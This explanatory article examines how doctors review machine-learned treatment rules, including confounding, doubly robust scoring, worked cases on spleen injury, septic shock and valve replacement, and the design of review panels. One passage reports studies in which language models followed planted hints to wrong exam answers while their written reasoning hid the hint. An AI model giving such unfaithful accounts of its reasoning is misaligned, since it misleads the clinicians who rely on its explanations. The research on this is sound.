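# Physician review of machine-generated treatment rules: how plain-text explanations bias clinicians' judgement

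## Treatment rules, written explanations and the doctors who review them

A treatment rule specifies which treatment to give to which patients. Committees of experts have written such rules for decades as clinical guidelines. Algorithms can now produce them too, by searching the records of past patients for groups who did better on one treatment than on another. The result is often a policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a recommended treatment. Each end point of the tree is called a leaf, and all patients who reach the same leaf get the same recommendation.

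Because a small decision tree can be written on a card in ordinary sentences, its developers can show it to doctors and ask whether it is sound. Doctors know things that are missing from the records, and if twenty of them think a rule is dangerous, it probably deserves another look. US regulators rely on a similar idea. Software that advises clinicians stays outside the legal definition of a medical device only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of the advice. In guidance of January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and on what data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, since clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice.

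All this assumes that a doctor can tell a good rule from a bad one by reading it, which is harder for treatment rules than it seems.

### No answer key

When a woman of 82 comes into hospital with a cough and a fever, a computer might help to diagnose whether she has pneumonia. It might also predict her risk of dying within the month, or recommend whether to give her antibiotics through a drip or as tablets.

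A scan or a laboratory culture can settle the diagnosis, at least well enough for doctors to take the result as the truth. They call such a test a reference standard, and Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list it among the things on which the validity of a diagnostic system depends. Time settles the prediction. Nothing settles the treatment question. Suppose she gets the drip and goes home after fourteen days. Would tablets have got her home sooner? No record can show it, because she never took them. What would have happened to a patient under a treatment that the patient did not receive is a counterfactual outcome, and with two treatments to choose from, half of the outcomes that matter are of this kind. Four imaginary patients make the gap visible:

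| Patient | Age | Treatment given | Days in hospital with drip | Days in hospital with tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | drip | 14 | unknown |
| B | 78 | tablets | unknown | 6 |
| C | 45 | drip | 4 | unknown |
| D | 51 | tablets | unknown | 6 |

Of the two older patients, the one on tablets went home eight days sooner, while the younger patient on the drip did slightly better than the one on tablets. An algorithm that took such figures at face value, over thousands of similar patients, would recommend tablets for the old and a drip for the young. But patient A quite possibly got the drip because she was much sicker than patient B, in which case she would have had a long stay on either treatment. This distortion, called confounding by indication, arises because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are. Statisticians can correct for it, for example with the doubly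 robust scores used to build many policy trees, but only using information that was recorded.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random. It shows which treatment did better on average across a group, but it cannot show which treatment patient A should have had. Few trials enrol enough people to check every leaf of a tree.

It is usually possible to check who was right when a doctor rejects a diagnostic system's output, but usually not when she rejects a treatment rule. Much of the experimental work on explanations comes from diagnosis, where researchers can score the answers, so its results need some care when applied to treatment.

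### Text that is the model and text about the model

Put into words, the rule that falls out of the table reads:

> For adults in hospital with pneumonia: if the patient is over 70, give antibiotics as tablets. Otherwise, give them through a drip.

This rule is invented, and nobody should use it to treat patients. But its two sentences state it completely, so a doctor can work out what it implies for a man of 71 and get the same answer as the computer. She can also see that the rule leaves out how ill the patient is. A model is interpretable if a person can read its whole reasoning directly in this way. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that models of the readable types count as interpretable only while they stay small enough. No doctor will read through a decision tree with four hundred leaves, even though all of its reasoning is visible.

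A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a model's output produced afterwards, because the model is too complicated to read or its owner keeps it secret. The best-known criticism of the practice is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Rudin (2018). She argues that an explanation that always matched the hidden model could simply replace it. Any explanation of a model that is still needed must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nothing in the text shows which cases those are.

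Worse, an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Models that predict re-arrest mostly use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data she worked with. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce the predictions of a model that never used race. A judge who read it would form a false belief about the model, perhaps a strong one.

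Rudin wrote before doctors could ask a language model for a treatment and get fluent paragraphs of reasons with it. Those reasons are also post-hoc, and they are even more loosely connected to the answer because nobody has fitted them to the model's behaviour. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. According to the paper, asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the two are sometimes connected.

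Tests on medical exam questions partly support this worry. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model write out its reasoning. They then blanked out the parts of the question behind each reasoning step, one step at a time. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited made a difference when removed. These figures overstate the problem, because a good physician who lists five findings in support of pneumonia would also keep her diagnosis if one of them were missing. Bolla and colleagues found the lowest scores on the easiest questions, which presumably contain the most spare clues.

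In another test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A reader of these explanations would have found medical reasons for an answer that the model had very likely taken from the hint.

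*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, and objects only to crediting it as an account of where the decision came from. The difficulty for a reviewing doctor is that a plain-text explanation may be either a rule or a reason for a recommendation, both written in ordinary sentences. "If the patient is over 70, give tablets" may be the model itself, but an added clause such as "because older patients tolerate a drip badly" is a person's or program's guess about why the rule came out as it did.

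Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means how a model works, not how the world works. The drip rule is interpretable, so a doctor can see which patients it assigns to which treatment, but not whether tablets are good for people over 70. Judging that requires the records and estimates behind the rule, which the doctor does not see.

### What the reviewer is answering

A doctor asked whether she "agrees" with a rule could be answering any of several questions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates three aspects of interpretability: whether the user can comprehend the model, whether it agrees with what is already known in the field, and whether it serves the user's purpose. These translate well to the clinic, where they become whether the reviewing doctor understands the rule, whether she finds it plausible,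 and whether she would treat a given patient by it.

Understanding is the easiest to test. On the definition that Fürnkranz and colleagues use, one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. A researcher can hand over ten patients and count the errors, which is a better check than asking "is this clear?" and getting a nod. (Does a patient of exactly 70 get the drip? Under the rule above, yes.)

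Plausibility is how well a rule or explanation, true or not, fits what the reader already believes. Fürnkranz and colleagues call something close to this "justifiability" and reserve "plausible" for whatever a user is likely to accept. Their example of a clear but unbelievable rule is that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

The drip rule shows how much the answers can differ. A junior doctor understands the rule but finds it implausible, because she thinks old people are frailer and need the drip most. Her patient is 50, though, and the rule recommends the drip she was already about to set up, so her answers are yes, no and yes. A geriatrician understands the rule and finds it plausible, because he has spent years watching drips keep old people in bed and leave them confused. But his patient is 82 and vomiting, and can't keep a tablet down, so he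 answers yes, yes and no.

Fürnkranz and colleagues treat the three aspects as a hierarchy, in which a model that conflicts with the user's prior knowledge will also have little practical value to that user. This assumption is reasonable for a whole model but fails for individual patients, as with the junior doctor, who follows the recommendation but doesn't believe the rule. How often doctors followed a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether they thought it was right.

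A doctor who passes the comprehension test is still not a neutral judge of the rest. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) reviewed twenty known biases that might affect how people read machine-learned rules. They took most of their evidence from general psychology and said that experiments on actual rules had yet to be done.

### Four words for going wrong

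Over-reliance means following wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which a computer misread heart tracings as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning that a new antibiotic will interact with her patient's blood thinner, and the patient bleeds.

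Both terms describe what happened but not why. A doctor who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided, so to see the machine's influence one has to know what she would have decided without it. The radiotherapy review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for a diagnostic program's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

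One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA's guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both in a treatment task. Correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software, apparently because they had stopped looking. That experiment used simple alerts, but a 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias when using language models for diagnosis. Article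 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override an output.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept what agrees with one's own view and doubt what does not. A surgeon who likes to operate, for example, might accept a rule that recommends surgery but demand to see the data behind one that recommends waiting. This bias can be hard to distinguish from deference to the machine. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes physicians who accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that suggestions make doctors favour whatever confirms their beliefs, but deference to the machine would produce the same pattern.

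Decisions about treatment rules are also hard to classify as over-reliance or under-reliance, because doing so requires knowing whether the advice was wrong. Nobody knows that for the 82-year-old woman.

The junior doctor finds it implausible that patients over 70 should get tablets. She may have found a fault in the rule. Perhaps in the past the sickest old people got the drip and did badly, and the algorithm wrongly attributed their poor outcomes to the drip. Or she may be wrong, because tablets spare old people a week in bed and she learned otherwise in training. She would read the same two sentences and make the same objection in both cases, so her objection alone doesn't show whether the rule is faulty.

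Adding the clause "because older patients tolerate a drip badly" gives the doctor something to check, since she can ask whether anyone recorded confusion or falls and whether those explain the longer stays. But the clause may also lead her to drop her objection without checking anything. If the rule is faulty, she has then dismissed the only sign of the fault.

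## How a treatment rule is learned from records and put into words

The invented rule about drips and tablets came from a table in which half the entries were unknown. An algorithm that learns from real records has to estimate such entries before it can compare treatments. Some methods do this inside the tree. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) describes others that first estimate the missing outcomes with whatever model suits the data and then train a tree on the estimates. Developers used this two-step approach for the three medical rules in this section, which concern injured spleens, septic shock and narrowed heart valves. Many of the possible errors occur before there is a tree to review.

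### Filling in the missing outcomes

The simplest approach is to train one model on the patients who had the drip and another on those who had tablets, then use both to predict how long every patient would have stayed with each treatment. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021) call this the direct method in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* and point out that it performs poorly when the predictions are biased.

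Another approach is to reweight the patients instead of making predictions. If three in four patients of a certain kind get the drip, each of those three is given a weight of 1/0.75, or one and a third, so that together they represent all four. This works badly when a treatment is rare. A patient who had a 2% chance of getting her treatment counts as fifty people, so if she happens to do well, her result is counted as fifty good outcomes.

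The doubly robust score combines the two. For one patient and one treatment *t*, it is:

> score(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + (*y* − *r*(*t*)) / *p*(*t*), if the patient received *t*
>
> score(*t*) = *r*(*t*), if the patient received something else

Here *y* is the outcome the patient had, *r*(*t*) is the outcome the model predicts for her under treatment *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the estimated probability that a patient with her recorded characteristics receives *t*.

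Patient A from the earlier table is 82 and went home after 14 days on the drip. If the model predicts 11 days for her on the drip and 9 on tablets, and three in four patients like her get the drip, her score for the drip is 11 + (14 − 11)/0.75 = 15 days. Her score for tablets is the predicted 9 days, because she never took them and there is no error to correct.

The correction averages out to zero over many patients if the predictions are right on average, and it removes the bias if the predictions are wrong but the probabilities are right. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

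Patient B, aged 78, took tablets and went home after 6 days. With the same predictions and probabilities as for patient A, her score for tablets is 9 + (6 − 9)/0.25 = −3 days. A hospital stay can't be negative, so the scores make sense only as averages over many patients. They also become more extreme as the probability of the treatment gets smaller.

Neither model can use information missing from the records, such as how ill patient A looked. Jo and colleagues note that researchers usually assume treatment depended only on the recorded characteristics, an assumption they can't check in practice. Researchers must also assume that every patient had some chance of getting each treatment.

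Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues (2025), in *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation*, show how much such unrecorded differences can matter. They studied patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, some of whom also had chemotherapy. They matched 108 patients who had chemotherapy with 108 who had surgery alone, based on estimated risk. After matching, 34% of the chemotherapy patients were alive without recurrence at five years, against 38% of the others. In the randomised trial they were trying to reproduce, the figures were about 49% with chemotherapy and 39% without. A rule learned from the matched records without further correction might well have advised against a treatment that had helped in the trial.

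### Searching for the tree

Once every patient has a score for every treatment, the algorithm could simply pick the best one for each person. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes the resulting policy as "complex and impractical to deploy", so its method, like the others here, restricts the choice to trees of limited size. If *x* stands for a patient's recorded characteristics and τ(*x*) for the treatment that a tree assigns to her, the algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest total of score(τ(*x*)) over all patients. (It looks for the highest total if a bigger number is better, as with years of life.)

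Here are the scores for the four imaginary patients, assuming that the model predicts 5 days on the drip and 6 on tablets for the younger two, and that they were equally likely to get either:

| Patient | Age | What happened | Score for drip | Score for tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | drip, 14 days | 15 | 9 |
| B | 78 | tablets, 6 days | 11 | −3 |
| C | 45 | drip, 4 days | 3 | 6 |
| D | 51 | tablets, 6 days | 5 | 6 |

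The estimated stays add up to 34 days if all four patients get the drip and 18 days if they all get tablets. The rule from the previous section, which gives tablets to the older two and the drip to the younger two, has the lowest total, at 14 days. Its estimated average of 3.5 days is shorter than any of the four patients actually stayed, which is a reason to be suspicious of a rule learned from so few people.

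The cut-off of 70 in the sentence is also less exact than it looks. Any cut-off between 51 and 77 sorts these patients in the same way and gets the same total. A doctor might spend some time wondering what changes at 70, though nothing in the data changes there.

Optimal Policy Trees, the method behind the spleen and valve rules below, revises earlier splits as it builds the tree, whereas older methods choose one split at a time and never change it. Developers limit the number of levels, penalize each extra split and set a minimum number of patients per leaf. That minimum applies to the total number of patients in the leaf, so a leaf can recommend a treatment that few or none of them received.

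### Three sentences about injured spleens

In *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma*, Panossian, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the records of 54,345 adults from American trauma centres. When a patient's spleen is injured, for example in a car crash, a doctor can watch and wait, remove the spleen (splenectomy), or thread a catheter into the splenic artery to block the bleeding from inside (embolization). The doctors in these records watched 83.8% of patients, operated on 13.1% and embolized 3.1%.

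Panossian and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate both the risk of death under each treatment and the probability of receiving it. They built the trees on half of the patients and estimated the results on the other half. A tree for patients who arrived with a systolic blood pressure under 70 mmHg, which is dangerously low, can be put into words like this:

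> For adults with a blunt injury of the spleen and a systolic pressure under 70 on arrival, divide the heart rate by the systolic pressure. If the result is below 1.551, embolize. If it is 1.551 or higher, remove the spleen if the patient received red blood cells within one hour, and embolize if not.

The shock index is the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure. Panossian and colleagues round its cut-off to 1.5 in their abstract, which is sensible for readers but changes the rule. A patient with a heart rate of 99 and a pressure of 65 has a shock index of 1.52. If he has been given red cells, he would have his spleen removed under the abstract's wording but undergo embolization under the tree.

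The question of whether a patient has received red cells is harder to apply than it sounds. When the records were analysed, the answer was already final. Ten minutes after the ambulance arrives, the answer may be "not yet", and the doctor can change it by starting a transfusion. The rule treats the answer as a fact about the patient, although it depends partly on what the doctors decide.

Among the patients with a pressure under 70, 36.46% died in hospital. Panossian and colleagues estimate that 18.4% would have died under the rule. They write that mortality "went from 36.46% to 18.4%", but no doctor had treated anyone by the rule. The lower figure is an average of scores like those in the table above, so its accuracy depends on the estimates behind it.

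For embolization, those estimates rest on very few patients. Only 88 of the 1,366 patients with a pressure under 70 had embolization. The rule recommends it for all 273 patients in the leaf for a shock index below 1.551, but only 21 of them had it. Mortality among those 21 was 0.14, or 3 deaths. This was the lowest mortality of the three treatments in that leaf, and Panossian and colleagues present it as agreeing with the tree.

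How much can 3 deaths in 21 patients show? A standard way to get a 95% interval for a small sample is Wilson's formula, where *q* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of patients and *z* is 1.96:

> (*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *q* = 3/21 and *n* = 21, this becomes (0.234 ± 0.175)/1.183, or about 5% to 35%. The top of that range is close to the 36.46% who died in the whole low-pressure group. The inverse weights don't reduce this uncertainty. Patients in the leaf had on average a 1 in 13 chance of embolization, so each embolized patient's prediction error counts about thirteen times. If one more of the 21 had died and the predictions had stayed the same, the leaf's estimated mortality under embolization would have risen by nearly five percentage points.

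The interval accounts only for chance, and it holds only if the 21 patients were typical of the 273, which they probably weren't. Doctors chose the 21 for a procedure that guidelines do not recommend for unstable patients, perhaps because they looked well enough to survive the trip to the radiology suite. The database had no detailed timeline of how patients deteriorated or when doctors intervened. It also lacked several CT findings, including contrast extravasation, a leak of dye that shows active bleeding. A doctor who saw such a leak would have taken it into account, but the algorithm could not.

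The guidelines that Panossian and colleagues cite advise immediate surgery for unstable patients, but the rule reserves surgery for those with both a high shock index and a transfusion. Panossian and colleagues also cite a study by Guinto and colleagues (2020) of 1,052 patients with low blood pressure and severe injuries, in which 29.7% died after embolization and 18% after splenectomy. Those patients were not randomised either, so the study doesn't refute the rule. But some evidence supports a trauma surgeon who objects to the rule, and she would not learn that from the rule's wording.

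The tree for patients with a pressure of 70 or more recommends embolization for the two most severe grades of injury, and for milder grades if the shock index is at least 1.181. About a quarter of all patients in the study had one of the two most severe grades, but doctors had embolized only 3.1% of all patients. A hospital that followed the rule would need many more radiologists on call. Researchers have used the same method for other emergencies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse of REBOA?* applies it to the use of a balloon that doctors inflate inside the aorta to slow bleeding.

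### Grading the tree on patients it has not seen

A tree built to have the best total score will owe part of that total to lucky scores, such as patient B's minus three days. If developers grade the tree on the same patients they used to build it, this luck inflates the grade. Cross-fitting avoids this. Developers divide the patients into, say, five groups, build a tree on four of them, grade it on the fifth, and repeat until they have used every group for grading.

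Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, report both figures, so the difference is easy to see. In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure collapse, and doctors start by giving norepinephrine to raise it. Zhang and colleagues asked when to add a further drug, either vasopressin or epinephrine. They calculated doubly robust scores for 2,415 intensive care patients and fitted a tree with four leaves:

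> If the highest dose of norepinephrine (or its equivalent) in the previous six hours was 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute or less, continue with norepinephrine alone for patients aged 60 or under and add epinephrine for older patients. If the dose was higher, add vasopressin when mean arterial pressure is 57 or lower, and epinephrine when it is above 57.

The tree uses the dose, the patient's age and the blood pressure, and it looks like a rule an intensive care doctor might have worked out from experience. Estimated mortality under the tree was 27.87% on the patients used to build it and 37.89% with cross-fitting, so about ten percentage points of the apparent benefit came from evaluating the tree on its own data.

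Adding epinephrine for every patient had an estimated mortality of 37.01%, so the whole tree did no better than the single instruction "add epinephrine". A reviewer could debate the age cutoff of 60 or the pressure cutoff of 57 at length without learning that the splits apparently did not lower mortality.

They were also unstable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the most common opening question came first in only about 20% of them, so the text would usually have begun differently. In another database, with 568 patients, the estimated average effect of adding epinephrine went from 9.66 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.73 points more, with an interval wide enough to include both large benefit and large harm.

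Zhang and colleagues acknowledge all this and state that the tree is not a clinical decision rule. They add that its advice for older patients fits poorly with the safety record of epinephrine, which has been linked to heart attacks. They also misdescribe one of their own results in the discussion, where they write that giving everyone epinephrine "underperformed" the doctors' own choices, 37.01 against 47.31. These figures are estimated death rates, so giving everyone epinephrine did better.

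### A leaf that failed at another hospital

Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*, built a tree for patients with a narrowed aortic valve. Doctors can replace the valve through open surgery (SAVR) or through a catheter (TAVR). The tree has five leaves and uses the heart's pumping strength, two measurements of the anatomy around the valve, and albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in frail people.

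Stoumpou and colleagues matched 236 patients from Hartford Hospital and predicted each patient's risk of dying within five years with surgery and with the catheter procedure. They trained the tree directly on those predictions instead of on doubly robust scores. To adjust for the remaining differences between the groups, they gave extra weight to surgery patients who died and catheter patients who lived, and tried different weights until they were satisfied with the tree.

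In one of the leaves that recommend the catheter, none of the 14 Hartford patients who had the catheter died, while 1 of the 9 who had surgery did. In the same leaf at St. Vincent's Hospital, 14 of the 60 catheter patients died (23.3%), and neither of the 2 surgery patients did. Stoumpou and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between the groups and to the higher risk of the catheter patients. They may be right, since 2 patients provide almost no evidence about surgery. But the Hartford figure was already weak evidence, because by Wilson's formula, no deaths in 14 patients is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 22%.

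The St. Vincent's records also lacked the CT measurements that the tree needs. Stoumpou and colleagues estimated them with models fitted on Hartford patients, so some people may have been placed in the wrong leaf. The failure could be due to the rule, the estimated measurements or the choice of patients, and the test can't show which. The leaves that passed the test are not much more reassuring, since one of them contained only 3 people at St. Vincent's, none of whom died.

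Stoumpou and colleagues defend the failed leaf by noting that doctors at St. Vincent's usually chose the catheter for such patients, but this shows only that the rule agrees with the doctors. Stoumpou and colleagues also, understandably, chose the final tree partly for its "clinical plausibility". If a cardiologist then finds the tree plausible, her opinion adds less than it seems to, because the developers had already discarded trees that she might have found strange.

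### What to print beside the rule

For each leaf, a reviewer needs to know how many patients received each treatment and how many of them died, with an interval. Developers can easily provide this because they already have the counts. The reviewer also needs to know how much better the recommended treatment did. Panossian and colleagues show this in their diagrams by colouring a leaf darker when the difference is larger, but the colour is lost when someone turns the tree into sentences, and the text reads "Embolize" whether embolization did better by ten points or by very little.

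For the rule as a whole, the doctor needs its estimated result on patients whose records were not used to build it, next to the result of giving everyone the same treatment. She should also know what the developers adjusted. Bertsimas and colleagues increased the weight given to chemotherapy patients who stayed free of cancer, continuing until the model's result matched the trial's. They also lowered some patients' scores for going without chemotherapy so that the tree would be less likely to withhold it. Both steps have a rationale, but they mean that the tree is not a plain finding from the records. In two of the three leaves that recommended chemotherapy, patients' outcomes showed no actual benefit from it. Bertsimas and colleagues reply that doctors would simply not use those leaves, which is fine as long as someone removes them from the tree.

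A rule also depends on the outcome its developers chose. Panossian and colleagues counted deaths from any cause, but only those in hospital. A fifth of their patients had a serious brain injury as well, so some of those deaths had little to do with the spleen. A rule's wording does not show which patients the developers left out. Zhang and colleagues dropped 620 of 3,035 patients because at least one treatment was nearly certain or nearly impossible for them, yet a doctor could easily apply the finished rule to such a patient.

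Missing information is the hardest item to summarise, but developers can list what they know is absent and estimate how much it could matter. Zhang and colleagues do this with the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and death, as a risk ratio, to explain away a result. The E-value for the effect of adding vasopressin was only 1.24, so an unrecorded factor with fairly weak associations would be enough to explain it away.

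With some of these facts added, one leaf of the spleen tree would read:

> The rule recommends embolization for patients with systolic pressure under 70 and a shock index below 1.551. Of 273 such patients, 21 had embolization, and 3 of those 21 died (14%, 95% interval 5% to 35%). The records did not include CT signs of active bleeding. Guidelines advise surgery for unstable patients.

A surgeon who reads this version will probably want to know who the 21 patients were and why their doctors chose embolization, questions she would have had no reason to ask after reading the original wording.

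## How physician review is designed and scored

A journal could publish two very different kinds of study as physician review. The developers of the spleen rule could email it to ten colleagues and ask for a mark out of ten, which would mostly measure whether the colleagues found the rule clear. Or they could give a set of patients to fifty surgeons they don't know and compare the surgeons' decisions with and without the rule, which would mostly measure whether it changed what they did.

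### Who reviews, and how many

Review panels have often been small. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, asked ten practitioners about a rule for treating HIV. Seven listed their job as medical doctor, one as radiology specialist and two as pharmacist. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, asked five British clinicians about a tree that predicts when doctors order brain scans, a diagnostic decision rather than a treatment decision. Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2008), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, had two physicians compare a tree of diabetes treatments with the French guideline.

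None of the ten job titles in the HIV survey shows whether the person had ever treated HIV. Specialists would know more about the drugs, but they also share training and habits, so they are likely to approve of a rule that repeats those habits. Reviewers who know the developers have a further reason to judge the rule favourably. One of the five clinicians in the *POETREE* survey had also helped Pace and colleagues turn a published guideline into a starting tree for one of their experiments, and so was not entirely independent of the project.

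Nine of the ten people in the HIV survey said they would consider using the recommendations. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is about 60% to 98%. When a panel agrees unanimously, the interval is 57% to 100% for five members and 34% to 100% for two. These intervals assume a random sample of doctors, but a handful of people who agreed to help is probably not a random sample.

Small panels are better at finding faults. If one doctor notices that a rule gives tablets to patients who can't stop vomiting, she has found a fault, however many of her colleagues missed it. If a share *f* of all doctors would notice a particular fault, the chance that at least one member of a panel of *n* notices it is:

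> 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of doctors who would notice | Panel of 2 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 23% | 40% |

Ten doctors will probably catch a fault that one in five would see, but they will probably miss one that takes rarer knowledge to spot. The chance of catching either fault is lower in practice, because these estimates assume that reviewers notice faults independently, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

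The comments that Pace and colleagues collected from clinicians are probably more useful than the scores, because whether an objection is correct doesn't depend on how many doctors make it. The clinicians objected that a rival method's triangular diagram hid the steady progression from normal memory to dementia. They also said that patients fall along a continuum of illness and rarely fit separate disease states.

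### What they see and what they are asked

A reviewer can see the whole rule, its recommendation for one patient, or both. If she sees only the rule, she may spot an odd cut-off or a missing factor, but she has to judge it mostly by whether it seems plausible. A recommendation alone lets her make a decision about a patient, as she would in the clinic, but she can't discover whether the rule leads to poor treatment for other patients. Seeing both gives her the most information, but researchers then can't tell which of the two influenced her unless other doctors saw only one.

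Tschernutter and colleagues showed respondents whole treatment rules, using data from a trial in which 1,056 patients with HIV received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. Their algorithm groups patients by ranges, such as age 13 to 62 and weight 47.8 to 87.09 kg, and calls each set of ranges a hyperbox. Patients who fit any of the five hyperboxes get both drugs, and everyone else gets zidovudine alone. The respondents also saw a decision tree and a linear score, which a doctor calculates by multiplying each patient characteristic by a fixed number and adding the results.

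The first three questions asked how interpretable the respondents found the logic of each format, from 0 for "black box" to 10 for "fully transparent", with 5 as neutral. The fourth asked whether they would consider using treatment recommendations presented in the new format. The appendix of *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* gives all ten replies, from which the averages are easy to work out:

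| Format | Average rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbox rule | 7.0 | 4 | 9 |
| Linear score | 5.6 | 3 | 9 |
| Decision tree | 8.2 | 7 | 9 |

Eight of the ten doctors rated the tree above the hyperbox rule, one rated it lower and one gave both a 9. The abstract describes the new rules as "highly interpretable", which is a strong description for an average rating of 7. The ratings also poorly predicted the fourth answer, on whether the doctor would consider using the rule. The doctor who gave the hyperbox rule a 4 would consider using it, while the only one who would not had given it a 6.

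None of the four questions was about whether the rule would treat patients well. Consider a man of 30 with HIV who weighs 70 kg, has never injected drugs and does not have haemophilia. His Karnofsky score, which measures general condition, is 90, which is good, and his count of CD8 immune cells is 1,200. HIV destroys another type of immune cell, CD4, which doctors count to follow the disease. The rule gives him both drugs if his CD4 count is 400, one drug if it is 420, and both again if it is 440. This happens because the algorithm sets the edges of each box at values that occurred in the data, and no box covers him at 420.

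There is no obvious medical reason for this, and a doctor who had to treat three such men by the rule might well have noticed. Tschernutter and colleagues argue that a readable rule lets doctors compare it with their medical knowledge, but their survey did not ask for that comparison. The trial was published in 1996, and stronger drug combinations had become the standard HIV treatment long before the survey, so the nine who said yes were almost certainly not endorsing the treatment.

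The five clinicians in the *POETREE* survey also rated only how well they could understand each model. A simple tree that ignored the patient's history got the highest average rating, 9.3 out of 10. Pace and colleagues' *POETREE* tree, which changes as a patient's history develops, got 8.3, the method with the triangular diagram 7.3 and a neural network 0.3. But the simple tree was worse than the *POETREE* tree at predicting which patients the doctors had sent for a scan. It scored 0.53, against 0.62 for the *POETREE* tree, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't mean the clinicians were wrong to rate the simple tree highest, because nobody had asked them about its predictions.

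### Whether they know the source

In the HIV survey, Tschernutter and colleagues labelled the hyperbox rule "our 'new' artificial intelligence" and told respondents that the existing systems came without theoretical guarantees of accuracy. Respondents therefore knew which format the researchers hoped would do well. The researchers also asked for replies by email, so they could see who had given which answers. Some respondents might have rated the hyperbox rule higher out of politeness. The tree still got higher ratings, so the preference for trees is probably real and may be larger than the figures suggest.

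Pace and colleagues did not tell the clinicians which method the researchers had developed. This guards against clinicians scoring it generously to be polite, but the way researchers present the alternatives can still affect the scores. They illustrated the neural network with rows of eight unexplained decimals for each visit, so a score near zero was almost certain. The clinicians also described the tree as the model most similar to their own approach to care, so they may have been rating familiarity as well as clarity, which hiding the names of the methods doesn't prevent.

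A reviewer who knows that an algorithm produced a rule may defer to it or distrust it for that reason alone. Researchers can measure this by telling half of the reviewers, chosen at random, that the same rule came from a committee of experts. They can also hide the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had physicians answer dermatology questions with the help of a language model that cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. The researchers removed the titles so that the doctors would judge each passage by its content.

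### Whether they decide first

To find out what a doctor would have done without the advice, researchers can compare her with doctors who get none or have her decide before she sees it.

Chanda and colleagues chose the second approach. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions, mostly about diagnosis or treatment. For each question, they picked an answer, saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

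Having the doctor decide before she sees the machine's advice gives researchers a baseline for every case and makes her think it through on her own. It also commits her to an answer, which confirmation bias may lead her to defend. A busy doctor who sees the advice immediately could defer to it more than such an experiment suggests.

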